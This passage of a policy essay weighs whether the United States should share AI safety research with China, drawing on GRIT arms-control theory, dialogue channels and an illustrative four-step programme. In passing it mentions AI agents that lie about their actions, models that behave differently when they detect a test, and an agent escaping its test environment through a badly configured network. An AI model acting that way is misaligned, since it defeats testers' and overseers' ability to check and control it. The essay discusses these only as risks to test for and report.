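Reported delays at Chinese developers have had causes other than safety concerns. In August 2025 DeepSeek postponed a model because it could not train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). In November 2026 limits on chips and new protections against distillation were delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K4, possibly into 2027, according to Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026).

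Published test results also give little sign that safety findings decide when a Chinese model comes out. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reported on a review by the American research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine had results available by launch. The companies may have tested their models privately, so this doesn't prove they were careless. A list of releases also wouldn't show any unsafe models that a company had quietly dropped.

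Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that companies whose funding depends on showing growth have reason to release products sooner. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) and MiniMax, are already publicly traded.

Chinese regulators can delay a launch. Companies that offer generative AI to the public may have to file with the authorities and pass a security assessment first. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after regulators had approved it. The authorities care a great deal about political content, so a better way to make a model follow instructions could help a company satisfy them sooner. An American alignment technique could therefore speed up the release of Chinese chatbots even if no one became more careless about disasters.

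The rules apply much less clearly to open-weight models. Zhao says that publishing the weights alone may not count as providing a service to the public. In its safety framework, a state committee asks developers to check safety during training, but this is only guidance. Chinese companies can therefore release open-weight models with few official obstacles, and a shared safety technique would remove little regulatory delay.

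Military systems are much harder to judge because armies rarely announce that they have postponed a weapon for being unreliable. Commanders want reliable systems because a drone that attacks the wrong target can hit their own troops. Unreliability probably holds back military AI more than it holds back chatbots, but no published figures show by how much.

### If the rival would deploy anyway

The strongest argument for sharing is that China will deploy its AI whether or not it is safe. If the power companies in the earlier example would make 10,000 adjustments a year in any case, halving the failure rate cuts the expected failures from 1 to 0.5 a year. If safer AI might instead lead the companies to triple their use, which would bring 1.5 failures, sharing still reduces the expected number of failures as long as the chance of tripling is below one half.

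The chance that safer AI leads a rival to deploy it faster looks low for open-weight models, because companies already release them quickly and competition gives them reason to continue. For military systems the chance may be well above one half, and the harm those systems do when they work as intended could outweigh the harm from any accidents that sharing prevents. A government could reasonably share a technique that makes chatbots harder to trick into helping with weapons, and withhold one that makes autonomous agents dependable enough for a battlefield.

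Whether China would deploy regardless also depends partly on the United States. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race as well, and rejects the assumption, common among supporters of racing, that each country does best by racing whatever the other does. An American government that speeds up its own development while sharing safety techniques may therefore be pushing China to move faster even as it helps China do so more safely. If the United States slowed down instead, China might have more room to be cautious, but the shared techniques would then be more likely to tempt China into uses it had been avoiding.

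The same uncertainty affects how convincingly sharing the research would show peaceful intent. If a technique would let the Chinese army use AI it had been afraid to use, a United States seeking dominance would withhold it, but a peaceful United States that feared that army might withhold it too.

Sharing tests for dangerous behaviour is less likely to speed up a rival's deployment than sharing techniques that correct it, which remove a reason to wait. A test can give a developer a reason to wait, as OpenAI's own tests did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If an American test showed Chinese engineers that their new agent lied about its actions, they would have to fix it, delay it or knowingly release a model that deceives its users. Running the test would not make a developer that always chose to release more dangerous, unless it used the test to train the model or treated a good score as permission to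 give the agent more freedom.

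## How an exchange could be arranged to reassure without leaking

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed "an arms race in reverse". One superpower would make a series of small conciliatory moves without waiting for negotiations, and invite the other to reciprocate. He called the method GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. It could suit a government that wants to reassure a rival by sharing AI safety research but isn't willing to risk much on a single disclosure.

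### Osgood's rules

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, printed six rules from Osgood's book:

1. The risk in each move should depend on how far the opponent has reciprocated.
2. The moves should vary in kind and place, and include scientific, cultural, economic, political and legal steps as well as disarmament.
3. The opponent should be unable to predict the field, place or time of a move before its announcement.
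4. The moves should express a sincere wish to reduce tension, because allies and enemies will soon notice if they don't.
5. The government should announce each move publicly in advance, as part of a deliberate policy, and invite the other side to reciprocate in some form.
6. It should continue for a considerable time, even if the other side doesn't respond at once or tension rises elsewhere.

Osgood's 1980 version, which has ten rules, puts much more emphasis than his earlier one on protecting the side that moves first in case the other cheats, according to Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear policy. In AI, this would let Washington share a safety test while keeping its cyber defences and chip controls. But the chip controls are a main reason for Chinese suspicion, so keeping them can make the shared test less reassuring.

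President Kennedy came close to trying the method in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. Within ten days of Kennedy's speech the two governments had agreed to install a hotline, and a treaty banning atmospheric tests followed that summer.

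This is weaker evidence for GRIT than it looks. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months earlier. Many of the gestures had little military value, and the treaty still allowed underground tests. Kennedy may not have been following Osgood. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said Kennedy had planned no moves beyond the speech, but Bidgood notes that a guide to Kennedy's papers lists a copy of Osgood's book.

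The thaw stalled by autumn, partly because of its own success. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni found that Soviet leaders had begun to offer initiatives of their own, which Washington had to match or spoil the new mood. West Germany was also objecting, and an American election was approaching. A government that opens an AI exchange this way should decide beforehand which Chinese offers it would be willing to match.

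A run of small gestures can also prove less than it seems to. Nicholas Wheeler, who studies trust between enemies, objects that nothing in GRIT ensures that a state will stay trustworthy when the stakes, and the temptation to cheat, are higher. In the earlier example, a gift that 80% of security-seekers and 60% of dominance-seekers would make raised Chinese trust from 40% to 47%. Four such gifts would raise it to 68% if each were an independent test. But a dominance-seeker that has decided to play along will make all four, so Beijing would learn nothing from the last three and trust would stay at 47%. Later moves have to demand more than earlier ones, which Osgood's first rule allows once the other side has responded.

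### Reciprocity without bargaining

Osgood's method has to be narrower for AI than it was for the Cold War. His rules would let Beijing respond to an American safety test by, say, easing rare earth exports. Sheehan would not want that, because he thinks a government that works on safety as a "half-hearted concession" will not make real progress. Washington could avoid the problem by asking only for responses that concern safety and never offering chip exports as a reward.

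Discussing the non-technical subjects that RAND prefers would leak little, although RAND concedes that even these could encourage riskier uses of AI. The United States would also give up so little by discussing them that it would prove almost nothing about its intentions. In Osgood's scheme, that is a reason to start with such subjects and then go further.

His rule about unpredictability fits AI badly. Surprise may have made a speech about nuclear tests more striking, but engineers who receive a security tool without warning will suspect a backdoor and need time to check it.

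### Ways to share less than the whole technique

A government can limit leakage by explaining a concept while keeping the design secret, as American officials did with the first nuclear locks. At a Brookings Institution discussion in October 2026, Sheehan suggested technical exchanges on testing AI systems that may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). American experts could tell Chinese ones how often they see this and roughly how much it distorts results, without handing over their detection software. A competent laboratory could then look for the problem in its own models. For a complicated technique, however, the concept alone may not be enough.

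Negative guidance, in which experts say only whether the other side is on the right track, reveals less at a time, but the answers can add up. Suppose Chinese engineers have 16 possible designs for a monitoring system and American experts know which one works. If the Chinese ask about the designs one by one, they may need 15 answers. If each question asks about half of the remaining designs at once, they need four. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one possibility among more than a million. The experts would therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as the length of the answers. The receiving side also takes a risk, because a hostile adviser could steer it away from a design that works.

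If the sender helps the receiver build its own version, the receiver doesn't have to fear a hidden switch. But if American engineers commented on a Chinese team's plans for a monitoring model, the team would also learn something about training good models, so this kind of exchange probably leaks more capability than the others described here.

Joint work on verification leaks much less, according to Bucknall and colleagues' ratings, and the two sides can do it in public. For example, in 1997 the US standards agency invited cryptographers from any country to propose a new encryption standard and to attack one another's proposals. A Belgian design won, and the American government later approved it for classified information. Foreign users could study the attacks themselves instead of taking the agency's word that the standard was sound.

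Governments can also report their own AI incidents. They can disclose, for example, that an agent escaped its test environment through a badly configured network, how long staff took to notice and what they changed, without giving the exact commands. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, calls his version of this "selective sharing". He would begin with limited information about worrying incidents, including ones already public, and expand from there.

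### Choosing a channel

Both leaderships are most likely to see a gesture, and to attribute it to the other government, if it is made in an official dialogue. Chan told the Brookings audience that it matters to have "that kind of green light from the top in China".

Official talks also break down easily, and Kimmel gives several examples. China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of an American spy plane with a Chinese jet in 2001 had also led to major pullbacks. After a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

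Others continue without achieving anything. In 2015 the two governments pledged not to hack for trade secrets "with the intent" of helping their companies. Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. He adds that both governments may have reasons to keep talking without acting, such as looking responsible or delaying binding rules.

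The AI talks are also vulnerable because they are part of the trade negotiations. On 25 November 2026, two days before the next AI session was due, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, and the trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027 (VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)). A trade dispute could therefore end the talks about AI agents that escape control.

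Track II talks can outlast such disputes. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) recounts the technical projects that Stanford University ran with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020. The unofficial nuclear dialogue that NTI supports has met several times since 2018 and has outlasted the official one. But only the participants see what their guests offer, and the credit goes mainly to the scientists and their institutions. A government can end these meetings by refusing visas, and a spy scandal can make them too risky to attend. Participants may also be too hopeful. In Kimmel's poll, Track II participants rated nearly every topic as more feasible for official dialogue than former negotiators did.

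When a state makes a gesture through a multilateral body, many governments see it, which makes it harder to deny or withdraw. However, the members share the credit, and a large member can block progress or leave. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. China traditionally prefers to discuss such matters at the United Nations, so the two governments may not agree on a venue.

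Anyone can read openly published research, including Chinese engineers who have never met an American official. Publication can continue even if a government walks out of talks, although a company can stop publishing whenever secrecy becomes more valuable. Beijing will usually credit the company or the researchers, and it has no reason to think that a paper published for everyone was meant to reassure China. A government that had paid for the work could claim more of the credit by publishing it with a Chinese translation and explaining why it was doing so.

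California state senator Jerry McNerney has suggested another route, telling 玉渊谭天 that the state could build trust and a framework for cooperation before Washington was ready. Such cooperation might produce useful safety work, but Chinese leaders would learn little from it about the intentions of the federal government, which controls the military and chip exports.

A sensible exchange would combine channels. Engineers could draft a test or a reporting form in Track II meetings, the two governments could adopt it and take the credit, and researchers could publish whatever is safe to release. The engineers would keep their contacts even if the official talks collapsed.

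### Chinese institutions that could take part

China has no single counterpart to the government institutes that test AI models in Britain and the United States. Its nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that appeared in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) described the association's main work as representing China abroad and judged its leaders' claims of government backing credible, but could not establish its exact relationship with the government.

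Three of its members do test models: the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Their tests range from whether a model damages China's national image to whether it gives advice on making dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues say the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. They would be natural partners for comparing tests.

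Tsinghua University, the centre of the network, would be more useful for making sure the leadership heard about a gesture. Chinese academics often advise senior officials, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, one of the association's leading figures, advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, belongs to the industry ministry, and part of it provides testing and other services to the military industry. Anything American experts gave to the whole association could therefore reach organisations that work for the military. Dealing with individual members would be safer.

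At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said regulators should focus on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation (DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*). Both ideas suit an exchange in which neither side asks the other to pause.

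### An illustrative programme in four steps

The programme below is an illustration with invented numbers and deadlines, and no government has proposed it. At each step, the United States would move first, publicly announce what it was doing and how it hoped China would respond, and go further only after China had responded.

| Step | Cost to the United States | What could leak | What would count as reciprocation | What should stop the programme |
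|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared glossary | Staff time, and some freedom to define terms to its own advantage | Almost nothing | China uses the agreed terms in its own rules | A year passes without an agreed text |
| Incident reports | Embarrassment, and complaints from American companies | Weaknesses that others have not yet repaired | China reports an incident that Americans did not know about | Either side attacks through a weakness it learned about from a report |
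| Results of tests on its own models | Secrecy about what the models can do | The abilities of unreleased models, and a target for training | China gives results in the same form, including failures | Repeated tests contradict the results, or developers train on the test |
| Jointly built verification tools | The ability to break a promise unnoticed | The layout and defences of data centres | China runs the tool at a comparable site of its own | Either side finds a backdoor or refuses to let the other check for one |

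A shared glossary would help, because the two governments have not settled on a name for the technology. After the September 2026 summit, the White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), while the Chinese statement kept the older term. Kimmel warns that when Chinese leaders call for "secure and controllable" AI, they may mean protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreigners. Stephen Wu, an American investor, has asked whether an "incident" in the new channel means a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash (The Straits Times). Examples would settle more than abstract definitions. The two sides could agree, for instance, that an AI agent breaking into a government health portal is an incident and that a chatbot inventing a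 train time is not.

Incident reports would start with cases already in the news, as Chan suggests, because the sender would lose almost nothing by sharing them. After six months, the United States would add a case that no journalist had found. Companies would fix a weakness before describing it to anyone abroad, and would never send the exact method of attack.

The reports would also prepare both sides for an emergency. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, notes that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not mounting a deliberate attack. Public statements in mid-November did not specify who would staff the new channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Officials who had exchanged a dozen routine reports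 would at least know whom to call and what the other side's reports usually look like. 玉渊谭天 wants consequences for governments that don't report as agreed. Penalties for failing to report make sense, but penalties for the incident itself would give both sides a reason to hide incidents.

Test results would be more sensitive. The subjects that scored highest on value and feasibility combined in Kimmel's poll included biological and chemical weapons and the dangers from non-state actors, but tests on those subjects also reveal the most about the country that wrote them. The United States could share only broad grades from such tests, without the questions, and only for models already on the market.

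To test for loss-of-control risks, the two sides could write a shared set of tasks so that their results are comparable. Each would also keep some equally hard tasks private. If Chinese models solved 80% of the shared tasks but only 45% of the Americans' private ones, the Americans would suspect that developers had trained on the shared set. Checking results would be easier for the Americans, who could repeat the test on any open-weight Chinese model. To make up for this, the United States might let a Chinese team choose some of the tasks used to test American models and watch the test remotely.

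The verification tool might estimate how much computing power a data centre had used for training. The teams would first try it on two small clusters of chips in a third country. One team would hide a training run and the other would try to find it, then they would swap roles. They would publish the code, and each team would build its own copy. The tool would not cover everything the two presidents have discussed. For example, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding on human control of military AI (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), and finding out whether an officer really thought before approving a target is much harder than estimating computing power.

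Invented rates show where the reassurance would come from. They give the share of each kind of government that would take each step after taking the ones before it:

| Step | Security-seekers that would take it | Dominance-seekers that would take it | Chinese trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared glossary | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Incident reports | 80% | 70% | 43% |
| Test results | 60% | 40% | 53% |
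| Verification tools | 40% | 10% | 82% |

More than two thirds of the gain comes from the verification tools, because they are the step a government with something to hide would most want to avoid. The earlier steps matter mainly because they build the working relationships and shared vocabulary that verification needs.

Announcing the whole programme in advance is also risky. If the United States took the first three steps and then refused the last, Chinese trust would fall from 53% back to 43%, its level after the incident reports. A government that doubts it will ever accept verification should announce only the steps it expects to take.

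The reasons for stopping listed in the table all concern conduct inside the programme. Osgood wanted initiatives to continue through hostile events elsewhere, so a new tariff or a visit to Taiwan should not end the exchange of incident reports. That would be hard to defend in Congress, but if either government could halt the programme over any quarrel, its continuation would depend on the general state of relations and would be weak evidence of either side's intentions on AI. Even when something inside the programme goes wrong, it is usually better to stay at the current step while the two sides investigate, because a complete halt would also cut off the people who could explain what happened.

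### Whether Beijing's beliefs have changed

A Chinese government that still feared American dominance would accept a useful safety technique once its engineers had checked it, so acceptance is very weak evidence that an exchange has reassured Chinese leaders. Suppose American analysts see a 30% chance that it has, and think the leaders would accept the next technique offered 95% of the time if reassured and 90% of the time if not. Acceptance should then raise the analysts' estimate only to 31%.

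Analysts should look instead for things that Chinese leaders would be reluctant to do if they were still afraid, such as using the incident channel in a crisis before accusing anyone. If Chinese engineers found an American AI agent inside a power company's network, reassured leaders might do this 80% of the time, and unreassured ones 40%. A call would raise the analysts' estimate that the leaders are reassured from 30% to 46%. An unanswered phone, as in 2023, would lower it to about 13%.

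Unprompted disclosure would also help show how threatened Beijing feels. If it reported a military laboratory accident that American intelligence had missed, it would be giving a possible enemy useful information that a frightened government would rather keep secret. Analysts could also compare what Chinese officials tell foreigners with what the Party tells its own members. Diplomacy could explain a friendlier tone in a summit statement more easily than a friendlier account of American AI in material for officials.

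Warmth between leaders is a poor guide to their intentions. In November 2026, days after Washington tightened its chip controls, Xi broke nearly five decades of precedent by welcoming Trump at the airport in Shenzhen with a hug. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, read the friendliness as an attempt to stop further controls (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Chinese leaders who feared American dominance had at least as much reason to be friendly as those who did not.

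The analysts would also have to separate the effect of the exchange from everything else happening between the two countries. They could record Chinese behaviour before the first step and write down what they would expect to see afterwards if beliefs had changed and if they had not. If Beijing became quicker over a year to treat AI accidents as accidents, while its behaviour over trade and Taiwan stayed the same, the exchange would be a more likely cause than if relations had improved on every subject at once. People who did not design the programme should make the judgement, because its designers would be inclined to see success.

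Fear of accidents and fear of domination also need separate tests. If Chinese officials asked detailed questions about American test methods and then talked less about reckless American laboratories, that would suggest they had become less worried about accidents, but it would not show they were less worried about domination. For evidence of the latter, analysts would need to see Beijing forgo a costly protection against American power, such as hardening its data centres against sabotage or rushing a military AI system into service. Even then, Beijing might have held back because it lacked money or chips.
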